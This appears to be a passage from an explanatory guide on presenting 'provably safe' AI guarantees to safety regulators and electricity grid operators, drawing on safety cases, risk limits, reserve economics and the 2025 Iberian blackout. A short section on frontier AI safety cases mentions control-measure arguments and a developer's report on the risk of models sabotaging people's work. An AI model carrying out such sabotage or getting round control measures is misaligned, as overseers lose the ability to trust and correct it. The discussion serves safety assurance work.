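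The 1 in 980 is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. ONR says operators should compare realistic estimates with its risk figures, so a regulator may well ask for a best estimate alongside the proved limit. If only the limit is available and it is too high, the operator hasn't yet shown that the site is safe enough, although it may be.

The 1 in 1,000 is the weakest number here because it is the engineers' opinion. Some researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a safety argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Operating experience would be a better basis for the number. By a standard statistical rule, about 3,000 site-years without an unnoticed model error would support a figure of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.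 A thousand similar sites could provide that in three years, if someone checked the records afterwards for errors the monitors had missed.

### What "provably safe" can claim

On these figures, the developer can claim that it has proved a limit within its model, but not that the site is provably safe. A proof also cannot establish that a risk is ALARP, because that depends on a judgement about cost. Regulators never use "safe" to mean free of accidents. HSE tells its staff that harm will sometimes occur even when an operator has reduced a risk as far as reasonably practicable.

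An honest sentence for the regulator would be:

> If the site behaves as our model describes, the chance of the controller causing a fatal accident is at most 1 in 57,000 a year. Once we allow for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong without our noticing, we can only guarantee that the risk is at most about 1 in 980 a year, which does not yet meet the 1 in 10,000 limit for the public.

Developers won't enjoy saying this, but a regulator who hears it will know to ask for either better evidence about the model or a safeguard that works without that evidence.

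### The certificate's place in a safety case

Operators in many industries set out such conditions in a safety case. ONR describes it as a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence, and it is easiest to picture as a tree. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Hawkins first specifies which pump is meant, what counts as routine, and that "adequately safe" means every hazard is ALARP. The argument is that the pump meets this standard if its makers have dealt with each known hazard. The top claim therefore divides into three, about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Each of these divides again until every claim rests on evidence, such as a test result.

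For the battery site, the top claim might be that the AI controller is safe enough to run the battery unattended while demand stays within a stated range. This depends on at least five further claims:

- The controller meets its specification within the world model. The evidence is the proof certificate and a record that the checking program accepted it.
- The specification covers every way the battery could seriously hurt someone. The evidence is a list of hazards that the site's engineers and the fire service have reviewed.
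- The world model matches the site. The evidence is measurements, including some from very hot days and from equipment faults.
- The controller on the site is the one in the proof. The evidence is a digital fingerprint of the installed software. Ammann notes that a regulator who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns this system and not some other one.
- If the model stops matching the site, the monitor notices and the backup takes over in time. The evidence is the results of drills.

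The certificate supports only the first claim. Showing a regulator the whole list makes the proof look less impressive, but it also makes the proof's purpose clear.

Hawkins recommends looking for challenges at each level of the tree. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a fire at a similar battery under the same controller. An undercutting challenge attacks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if all the measurements come from one mild summer, they don't show that the model is right in January, though it may be.

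Under ONR's guide, a safety case should also disclose whether the operator used AI to draft it, put together its arguments or do the analysis. This requirement matters for Safeguarded AI because, under Dalrymple's scheme, AI helps to write the world model and finds the proof, so the disclosure would cover a large part of the evidence.

### How the question changes by sector

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) raises the prospect of the kind of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Nuclear and aviation regulators measure risk in different units from each other, and some other regulators do not count deaths at all.

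| Sector | Unit of risk | Main document | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (Britain) | Risk of death per person per year, and yearly frequency of large accidents | Safety case for each stage of the plant's life | The site's licence holder, which cannot delegate responsibility; ONR grants the licence |
| Large passenger aircraft (US and EU) | Probability of each dangerous failure per flight-hour | System safety assessment | The manufacturer certifies that it complies; the aviation authority issues a type certificate |
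| Medical devices (US and EU) | Probability and severity of harm, weighed against benefit to patients | Risk management file and clinical evidence | The manufacturer; an independent body (EU) or the Food and Drug Administration (US) must also agree for riskier devices |
| Banking (Britain) | Money lost, and how much the bank relies on the model | Model inventory and validation reports | A named senior manager; the board approves the overall framework |

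A nuclear inspector would want to know how the battery's risk varies through the year. ONR expects operators to justify periods of heightened risk explicitly rather than hide them in a yearly average. If most of the 1 in 57,000 risk fell in the coldest week of January, the operator would have to justify the risk during that week. ONR also expects operators to update a safety case when a plant's surroundings change. For a battery, such changes would include thirty new electric cars on the street.

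Britain's figures for tolerable nuclear risk may soon change. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised an overly conservative culture and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026 the government said it would convene an expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret the existing framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). ONR (2026) is waiting for the panel's findings before updating its own framework. In the meantime it proposes to rename its numerical targets "risk indicators". Inspectors would use the stricter of its two levels to decide when to stop asking for improvements, and operators would not have to treat that level as a goal.

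The best-known figure in aviation is one in a billion per flight-hour, the maximum probability allowed for each type of failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. It appears in the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 circular on system design (AC 25.1309-1B) and in the European equivalent. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one system-caused accident per ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic types of failure and divided the allowance equally among them.

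The battery's certificate allows one fatal accident per billion half-hours, or two per billion hours, so it would narrowly miss this target despite passing HSE's yearly test. An aviation regulator would have a more basic objection, because aviation standards do not assign a failure rate to software errors. They instead require a more rigorous development process the worse the consequences of an error would be. They also prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A regulator who thinks this way would care more about the independence of the backup controller than about how low the certified accident rate is.

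Medical devices have no national risk limit to quote. Under the international standard ISO 14971, each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. European law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, with no mention of cost. Patients usually get the benefit as well as bearing the risk, whereas people who live beside a battery may bear the risk without benefiting. The Food and Drug Administration has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014. Its December 2024 guidance lets makers of AI-enabled devices describe updates in advance, along with how they will test them. An advocate could suggest a similar plan for an AI controller that its developer expects to retrain.

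Bank supervisors worry that a model will lose money or mislead the people who rely on it. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles (SS1/23), in force since May 2024, apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These banks must list their models, have independent staff validate them, and make a senior manager responsible for the framework. Bank model supervision is the closest match to the world model problem because supervisors assume from the start that models can be wrong.

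Banks can also test their risk models fairly quickly. A bank's model might predict a daily trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times in 250 trading days. If the bank exceeds it ten or more times in that period, international banking rules put the model in a "red zone" and the bank must hold more capital. A sound model would do that badly by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. Nobody can test the battery's certificate this way, because supporting a claimed fatal accident risk of one in a billion per half-hour with 95% confidence would take about 171,000 years of operation at one site without a fatal accident.

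### Paper safety

In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 called "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reports that the Ministry of Defence paid the Nimrod's manufacturer several hundred thousand pounds to write the aircraft's safety case, which took four years. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base played no part, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, with 40% of the risks still unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave's wider complaint was that safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety",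 in which people assumed that equipment was safe and then looked for ways to say so.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has criticised safety cases in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. As Hawkins summarises, she also objects that engineers often write the case too late to change the design, and that they treat the document as the goal. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the result a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it.

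Defenders of safety cases accept part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins regard confirmation bias as a credible risk, but reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, questioned whether the bias is specific to safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he asked why civil aircraft assessors don't suffer from it "in spades". Another message to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that the writer has seen no systematic bias. These impressions come from experienced people and may be right, but assessors who share a bias would find it hard to notice. Hobbs (2015) takes the opposite view in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*,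 saying research has shown that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to produce.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly, but to make them short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to remind the people writing them that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but not the new name, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by Britain's Military Aviation Authority. The 2025 nuclear review still called for safety cases to stop being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

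A proof certificate removes one opportunity for bias, because the checking program accepts or rejects a proof whatever anyone hopes. But people still choose the specification and the world model, and they can choose ones that make the proof easy. A certificate may also discourage questions. Haddon-Cave warned that complicated diagrams of safety arguments can dazzle people into overconfidence, and a machine-checked proof that nobody in the room can read could easily do the same. An advocate can reduce these risks by having the site's own engineers list the hazards before anyone writes the specification, and by paying someone independent to look for flaws in the safety case. The regulator should see any objections that remain unanswered.

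### Safety cases for frontier AI

Some developers and researchers now apply the idea to general-purpose AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer might make: that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the AI is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. That year, researchers at Britain's AI Safety Institute helped write a template for the first kind of argument, covering whether a model is capable enough to assist cyberattacks.

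Companies have used similar reviews in their own decisions. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's listed levels of dangerous capability. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, though not with all the reasoning.

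A regulator used to HSE's figures would find "very low" hard to use, because it might mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Nobody has a world model of a chatbot's users from which to calculate a number. Inventing one would be worse, since it would look like the battery's 1 in 57,000 with no proof behind it. The developer can still describe the evidence in a form that the regulator can check, such as which tests the model failed, who else ran them, and what result would have stopped the release.

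An argument from inability should also have an expiry date. ONR normally expects nuclear operators to fully review their safety cases at least every ten years. But a claim that a model cannot help with a cyberattack may become false within months if the developer trains the model further or users give it better tools.

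## Making the case to electricity grid operators

Electricity grid operators also work to numerical limits, measured in hertz, megawatts and hours, and some of these limits apply every second. When ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, it said that even small improvements in the energy sector could save huge sums. That argument may appeal to people who pay electricity bills, but control room staff have to answer for blackouts, so they will want to know what the AI would do when the grid is under the most strain.

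### What a control room does

Mains electricity in Britain alternates 50 times a second, or at 50 hertz (Hz), and large generators spin in step with it. When people use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The frequency rises when they use less. *Balancing costs*, by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), explains to the public that demand changes as people cook or put the kettle on, and supply changes with the weather and fuel prices. NESO took over running Britain's grid from a part of National Grid in October 2024. Its control room matches supply to demand by telling power stations, batteries and other providers to produce or consume more or less.

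British rules normally keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. If it falls to 48.8 Hz, relays start cutting off customers automatically, in up to eight stages. Bell's independent report for the energy regulator Ofgem, *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026), describes this as a last resort to save the rest of the system from collapse. It last happened on 9 August 2019, in an event that affected over a million customers. In the year to March 2026, the frequency was never more than 0.5 Hz from its target for over a minute, and only once more than 0.3 Hz, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report Reported Metrics Annex* (2026). Anyone who offers to improve on current practice would have to do better than this.

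Reserve is generation or demand response that the operator keeps ready in case supply and demand diverge. A gas power station might run below full output so that it can produce more within minutes, and a battery can respond in about a second. Holding reserve costs money even when nobody uses it. Operators also rely on inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, which slows any fall in frequency and gives the reserve time to respond.

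The operator must also keep the grid running if it suddenly loses its largest generator or line. Engineers call this N-1, because a system of N parts has to keep working with N minus one. Britain's rulebook lists the failures that NESO must prepare for, called "secured events", which include the loss of two circuits at once. If one of these failures would push the frequency outside its limits, NESO must change how it runs the grid before anything fails. If it doesn't, it has broken the rule even if no failure occurs.

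Planners also use the loss of load expectation, the average number of hours a year in which they expect supply to fall short of demand. Governments use it to decide how much capacity to buy years ahead, but it doesn't help engineers decide what to do on the day. The British standard is three hours a year, which ministers kept in July 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Capacity Market reset*. The expected shortfall is usually much lower. NESO's *Winter Outlook 2025–26* put it below 0.1 hours for that winter.

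### The standards and who enforces them

An advocate who quotes the wrong country's limit will lose an engineer's attention quickly.

| | Britain | United States and most of Canada | Continental Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 50 Hz, normally within 0.5 Hz; automatic disconnection of customers from 48.8 Hz | 60 Hz; automatic disconnection from about 59.5 Hz in most areas | 50 Hz, normally within 0.05 Hz; automatic disconnection from 49 Hz |
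| Sudden loss to survive | Each secured event on the official list | The most severe single failure, with supply and demand back in balance within 15 minutes | Any single failure on the list; shared reserve covers a loss of 3,000 MW |
| Expected shortfall | 3 hours a year | Commonly one day in ten years | Each country sets its own, often a few hours a year |
| Enforcement | Ofgem, through NESO's licence; the government sets the three-hour standard | The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), under a federal regulator in the US and provincial authorities in Canada | National energy regulators |

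Under the American "one day in ten years" convention, planners usually count any day with a shortfall, however short, so ten minutes on one evening uses up the whole decade's allowance. The convention doesn't allow 24 hours of blackout spread over the decade. States and regional bodies apply it in planning, whereas NERC's operating standards are binding, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

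Bell writes that after a power failure in Britain, the government, Ofgem and the people who lost power will ask whether the operator was doing everything it was supposed to do. NESO should have been ready for any secured event, but the rules accept other failures as "residual risk". Bell found some of the wording on frequency too ambiguous for an inquiry to reach firm conclusions, which gives operators another reason to be cautious.

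### The words operators already hear

On 8 September 2026, the UK government asked the energy industry for evidence about AI. Its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) proposes three principles for using AI in the energy system: lower bills, a more efficient system that supports decarbonisation, and energy security. A gatekeeper for AI-controlled batteries could contribute to all three. If operators could trust an AI to time their charging, they might keep fewer gas plants on standby, waste less wind power, and still have protection against a dangerous instruction.

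The government lists electricity bills first and security last. A minister may well prefer that order, but a control-room engineer has a duty to keep the system secure and can pursue savings only while meeting that duty. It makes sense to use the same headings for both readers and reverse the order for the engineer.

Many of the ideas behind Safeguarded AI are already in the document under other names. The government wants "credible fallback options", including a way to return to less autonomous operation, and a backup controller provides this. It also recommends staged deployment, "shadow operation" (running the AI alongside the people in charge without letting it act) and a gradual transfer of responsibility. It asks how to "stage autonomy safely", and an advocate could answer without first having to explain why the question matters.

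The word "model" can confuse grid engineers. When the government warns of "model drift", it means that an AI system may become less reliable over time. In Safeguarded AI, the most important model is the mathematical description of the grid. An engineer who hears "the guarantee holds while the model is accurate" may think of the AI system instead. "The guarantee holds while our description of your network is accurate" is clearer and encourages the engineer to check the description.

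In its 2025 draft guidance, *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, the regulator Ofgem asks for AI that is safe, secure, fair and sustainable, with precautions in proportion to the risk. It considered existing rules adequate for the time being and wanted to avoid placing new requirements on companies. So anyone who begins a pitch by calling for a new regulatory regime starts by disagreeing with Ofgem. It would be easier to show how a proof certificate could help a company meet its existing duties.

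Under the draft, company boards are also accountable for AI, and their members should know the "assumptions and potential shortcomings" of the models they rely on. An advocate can therefore list the conditions on a guarantee on a page headed "Assumptions and shortcomings". This page helps directors do their job, though in most sales documents it would look like an admission of weakness.

### What researchers have offered

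SAGEflex, an ARIA-funded project at Oxford, aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. One central computer could not easily direct so many devices, so the team uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error to act together. The industry has not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*. Thomas Morstyn, who leads the project, says he wants to give operators confidence in the method.

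The offer is well aimed because it starts from the operators' own objection. The team planned a set of test problems of increasing difficulty, a software platform, and an extension of the platform for ARIA's gatekeeper. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two outputs from 2026. One is a training method that accounts for network limits and uncertainty, and the other uses AI to adjust data centres' power consumption in response to frequency changes. Both are useful, but neither is the gatekeeper, and an operator could not yet cite either as proof that the agents are safe.

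A second project is closer to the control room's daily work. NESO's existing method of setting reserve changed only twice a year, with the clocks, to reflect summer and winter. The Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, worked with NESO on a machine-learning model that uses forecasts of weather, power flows and breakdowns to recommend a new reserve figure for every half-hour. Engineers can choose how much risk to accept and see how each choice changes the recommendation. The model also has to show what contributed to its figure and by how much.

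According to Smith Institute's *Using explainable AI to reduce risk and improve efficiency*, the model could save over 300 MW of reserve in each half-hour once live, and "millions of pounds a week" when energy prices are high. These are the developer's estimates, not results from live use. They also leave out how often the smaller reserve would have been insufficient, which is the number an operator needs most.

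NESO also has its own AI programme, Volta, for forecasting and for deciding which plants to run. Ahmadi's *Control room evolution* sets out a roadmap in which new tools shadow the control room before a complete system does. NESO has known for a few years that AI could transform its work, so an outsider would do better to ask which part of Volta lacks a guarantee that its engineers would like to have.

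### What 300 MW less reserve is worth

Suppose an AI lets the operator hold 300 MW less reserve, and reserve costs £10 per megawatt per hour. The operator saves £1,500 every half-hour, or about £26 million a year.

Now suppose that the operator is sometimes 300 MW short as a result, and that each megawatt-hour customers go without costs them £6,000. Half an hour of this costs £900,000. The saving breaks even when the chance of an extra shortfall in any half-hour is:

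$$\frac{1{,}500}{900{,}000} = \frac{1}{600}$$

That is about 29 half-hours a year, or 15 hours. If the AI causes fewer hours of shortfall than this, society gains on average.

The 300 MW matches the Smith Institute's estimate, but the £10 is only a round number. Reserve prices vary with the season and the hour, and the institute's claimed saving of £2 million a week from holding 300 MW less implies a price of about £40 per megawatt per hour. The £136.3 per MWh that NESO published for "margin actions" in March 2026 is an average price for producing extra energy, which is a different service from keeping a plant available, so it can't replace the £10.

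Since 2018, British market rules have valued each megawatt-hour that customers don't receive at £6,000. The government used a much higher value, about £17,000, when it set the three-hour standard in 2013. It estimated that a megawatt of new capacity cost about £47,000 a year, so building more was worthwhile only if customers would otherwise go without that megawatt for at least 47,000 ÷ 17,000, or about 2.8, hours a year. Bell warns that any such value is open to dispute, because the harm depends on what people are using electricity for, whether they have an alternative, and how long the power is off.

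These choices change the answer considerably:

| Price of reserve per MW per hour | Saving per year | Break-even if a lost MWh costs £6,000 | Break-even if a lost MWh costs £17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £26 million | 15 hours a year | 5 hours a year |
| £40 | £105 million | 58 hours a year | 21 hours a year |

Fifteen hours is five times the three-hour standard, but the two figures measure different things, so adding or subtracting them would be a mistake. The standard concerns whether the country has enough power stations, while the shortfalls in this example could happen with plenty of power stations if too few of them were ready. The comparison shows that a deal can pay for itself on paper while causing more hours of shortage than any minister would want to defend, though it doesn't show that the AI would break the standard.

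### Why an average saving does not persuade

Grid operators have a duty to prepare for particular failures, and saving money elsewhere does not excuse them from it. If holding 300 MW less reserve would leave NESO unable to cover the loss of a large power station, it cannot justify that decision to Ofgem by citing £26 million in savings.

The savings and the blame also go to different people. NESO recovers its balancing costs from the users of the transmission network, so most of any saving should eventually reach them, but NESO's managers will face the inquiry if the power fails. A control-room engineer will not be asked to justify rejecting the AI, even though doing so may cost each household about a pound a year.

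Averages also hide the days when spare capacity is short. NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026) records that during that month's record heatwave, NESO warned the market more than once that its spare capacity was tight. Holding 300 MW less might do no harm on a mild, calm night, but on one of those hot afternoons it could lead to a power cut rather than just a warning. The power cut could also exceed 300 MW, because the relays disconnect customers in large blocks if the frequency falls far enough.

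Operators do trade risk against cost. Since 2021, NESO and its predecessor have published a report on how they balance the two when managing grid frequency, and Ofgem decides whether to approve it. Ofgem's latest decision is the best available guide to what persuades this audience, because it concerned a real proposal to hold a smaller safety margin.

In 2025 NESO presented Ofgem with a plan that it calculated would lower both costs and risk. It proposed to cut the minimum inertia on the system by 15%, from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds, which it estimated would save up to £96 million a year. An earlier cut, from 140 to 120, had gone well and had saved £258 million by NESO's calculation. NESO also planned to buy 200 MW more of a fast battery service. It calculated that with both changes the frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz about once in 23 years instead of once in 7.3.

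Ofgem still said no at first. Of the 15 organisations that answered its consultation, nine were against. Many worried about the speed, since NESO planned to make the whole change in five weeks. Bell, whom Ofgem had asked to examine the evidence, broadly agreed that NESO could reduce inertia without adding too much risk. But he found that NESO had not presented its case clearly enough to give people full confidence. He wanted to see how well its simulations matched real events, where its probabilities came from, and which of its assumptions were deliberately cautious. He also thought some dangers needed more attention, including the possibility that the automatic relays would no longer work properly on a grid with so many solar panels.

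In December 2025, Ofgem refused approval and told NESO to revise the report. NESO resubmitted it in March with clearer evidence for its simulations and probabilities. It also doubled the trial to at least ten weeks and added a stop at 110, with written criteria for deciding whether to go further. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), published on 28 May, approved the plan with the inertia target and estimated saving unchanged.

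This is one case, and it isn't possible to tell which of the changes made the difference. But the applicant was the system operator itself, with years of data and a saving of £96 million a year, and it still had to wait about a year from its first submission. A research team with a new kind of AI should expect at least as many questions.

### Rewriting the pitch

A typical first attempt might be: "Our provably safe AI could save £26 million a year by reducing unnecessary reserve." An engineer could object that the sentence leaves out what the proof covers, that the saving depends on an invented price, and that "unnecessary" insults the people who chose the current amount of reserve.

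A better version asks for less and puts security first:

> We would like to run a reserve-setting tool beside your control room for a year, with no connection to your equipment. Every half-hour it will recommend an amount of reserve and show the forecasts behind that figure. We have proved that it never recommends less than you need to survive the loss of your largest generator or line, provided our description of your network is accurate. We would like your engineers to check that description before we start. On difficult days the tool may recommend more reserve than you hold now, but on average we expect it to recommend about 300 MW less. We will report every half-hour in which its figure would have been too low, starting with the days when you had the least to spare. Before the trial starts, we will agree with you on what result would end it. We would discuss savings only after that. They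 might be about £26 million a year if reserve costs £10 per megawatt per hour.

Control room staff can accept the proposal without changing how they run the grid, and Ofgem can see in advance how the decision will work. The proposal also separates what the team has proved from what it only expects.

A year-long trial is too short to show that the tool almost never causes shortfalls. By the usual statistical rule, the tool would need about 1,800 half-hours without a shortfall, or just under six weeks, to show with 95% confidence that shortfalls are rarer than 1 in 600. Showing that it adds less than three hours of shortfall a year would take six months, and showing that it adds less than 0.1 hours would take 15 years. Weather makes the trial even less conclusive, because bad half-hours tend to come together and a mild winter might contain hardly any. The team should therefore also run the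 tool on records from past years, including the worst days it can find. It should tell the operator that these tests can reveal a bad tool much faster than they can show that a tool is very good.

### Checking a published pitch

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) made the case for AI on the grid to general readers in June 2025, five weeks after a blackout across Spain and Portugal. It clearly restates Dalrymple's argument against relying on tests, including the condition that the mathematical model must match reality. But several of the surrounding facts would be hard to defend to grid engineers, and some have aged badly.

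He wrote that the Spanish authorities were still investigating the blackout, and that experts at the national grid thought it was probably related to fluctuations in renewable energy and "subsequent problems in grid synchronization". He suggested that AI could help by choosing better times to charge and discharge storage, and by keeping renewable power from disturbing the grid's frequency.

The official investigation, by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators across Europe, instead found that the blackout began with high voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published in March 2026, describes the sequence. Voltage, which is roughly the electrical pressure on the lines, rose too high in Spain, and generators disconnected to protect themselves. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further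 and more generators disconnected. Spain lost about 2,000 MW in three large steps within 20 seconds. This cascade then caused the frequency to collapse and the peninsula to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.

The panel found no single root cause. Many wind and solar plants were on fixed settings that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional power stations controlled voltage less than the rules required. Spain also allowed voltages up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected. Operators had to switch on shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected just before the collapse, and there was no time to connect the rest.

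Dalrymple was partly right about renewables. Fast changes in the output of plants on fixed settings did make the voltage fluctuate. But the fault lies in how those plants respond to voltage, and it doesn't show that a grid with a lot of wind and solar power must be unstable. The distinction was politically sensitive in Spain, where the blackout had raised doubts about renewable energy and the planned closure of nuclear plants. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the government and some experts rejected claims that renewables had exposed the grid to a blackout. An advocate who repeats the early explanation takes a side in that argument, probably without meaning to.

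The error also affects the technical proposal. One of the article's examples of a safety requirement is "never let voltage drop below X level", but in Spain the voltage went too high. An AI proven to meet that requirement could still have allowed the cascade to continue. Cutting off customers, the standard defence against falling frequency, did not stop the cascade, and it tends to raise the voltage further because it leaves lines lightly loaded. According to the summary on ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the technology for the recommended solutions can already be deployed. A Spanish engineer might therefore ask why the job needs frontier AI if an automatic switch could do it.

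The article's claim about balancing costs also has problems. Dalrymple wrote that "the UK's National Grid" was spending over £3 billion a year on balancing, but National Grid had stopped being the system operator eight months earlier. The latest full-year figure at the time was £2.7 billion, according to pv magazine, which attributes it to NESO. The cost rose to £3.09 billion in 2025–26, so his figure is about right for that year, but the year had barely begun when he wrote.

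ARIA's launch announcement had given a figure of £7 billion for 2022/3, more than double NESO's total for any of the following three years. Energy prices were exceptionally high in 2022, which may explain part of the gap, but the announcement doesn't give a source or explain what the figure includes. An operator who reads both documents will see that the programme's estimate fell by more than half within seven months, with no mention that the two figures cover different years.

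The breakdown of the cost matters more than the total. In 2024–25, £1.7 billion of the £2.7 billion went on thermal constraints, which arise when power lines cannot safely carry all the electricity that people want to send through them. NESO typically pays a Scottish wind farm to produce less and a gas plant further south to produce more. In March 2026, constraints of all kinds cost £303 million out of £373 million. Better judgement about reserve would not remove these costs. Dalrymple presented the cost as a result of operators keeping extra fossil fuel plants ready because they cannot tell how close they are to a blackout, but such caution accounts for only some of it. The £26 million in the reserve example is less than 1% of the year's bill, and an advocate who mentions £3 billion or £7 billion alongside it encourages people to expect a far bigger saving. AI might also reduce congestion,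 for instance by timing when batteries on the right side of a bottleneck charge and discharge, but that is a separate proposal and would need its own evidence.

These mistakes are small, and a general reader would probably miss them, but grid engineers would notice. Most grid engineers can't check a machine-generated proof during a meeting, but they can check who runs the grid, what balancing costs and why Spain lost power. If the advocate gets those facts wrong, the engineers have good reason to doubt what they can't check, starting with the claim that the mathematical model matches their network.

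An hour of preparation would prevent most of this. The advocate can take each figure from the operator's own reports, write the year beside it, and ask someone who has worked in a control room to read the draft. The paragraph on Spain could then become:

> In April 2025, rising voltage set off a chain of disconnections that blacked out Spain and Portugal in less than half a minute. Investigators found several causes, and engineers can fix many of them without AI. A safeguard that monitored only for low voltage or low frequency would have missed the start of the blackout. We would like your help listing what ours should detect.

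## Stating probabilities and uncertainty

In the rewritten grid pitch, the research team "expects" its tool to recommend about 300 MW less reserve. One engineer may take "expects" to mean almost certainly and another to mean slightly more likely than not, and the team won't find out unless it asks. Readers interpret words for probability differently even when an organisation publishes exact definitions of them.

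### How readers interpret "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives each of its probability terms a fixed range. "Very likely", for example, means more than 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what probability the phrase conveyed, and their average answer was 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

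*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found that people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. The study covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers therefore tend to underestimate probable harms and overestimate improbable ones.

Budescu (2016) describes the group's test of a remedy, which was to put the numerical range beside the term every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Some participants, chosen at random, saw IPCC sentences in the usual form, along with the table that translates the terms. Others saw the sentences with the ranges included, and their answers matched the definitions better. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even among people who saw the figures, only 40% gave matching percentages. Budescu told them that some readers' own views of the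 climate may have influenced their answers.

The severity of an outcome may also affect how people read probability words. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* reports an experiment with science undergraduates, and warns that fixed definitions of these words could lead readers to underestimate the chance of very damaging outcomes. For a rare catastrophe, that underestimation would work against the pull towards 50%, so an advocate who writes "unlikely" can't predict whether a reader will overestimate or underestimate the risk.

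Intelligence agencies have fixed scales too, but they don't match the IPCC's or each other's.

| | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest term | "Exceptionally unlikely": below 1% | "Almost no chance": 1–5% | "Remote chance": up to 5% |
| "Unlikely" | Below 33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| "Likely" | Above 66% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| "Very likely" (UK: "highly likely") | Above 90% | 80–95% | 80–90% |

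"Unlikely" could mean 5% in a climate report and 45% in an American intelligence report. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the American intelligence scale on 924 people. Putting the percentage range in brackets after the word raised agreement with the scale from 32% with no guidance to 66%. Putting the range in a pop-up or a separate table helped little.

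These scales also don't distinguish between the very small risks that safety regulators work with. HSE's limit for the public's yearly risk of death is a hundred times higher than its "broadly acceptable" level, but both count as "exceptionally unlikely", so an advocate has to give the number.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Advocates often leave out the range around a number because they fear it will make them look unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty"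 and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

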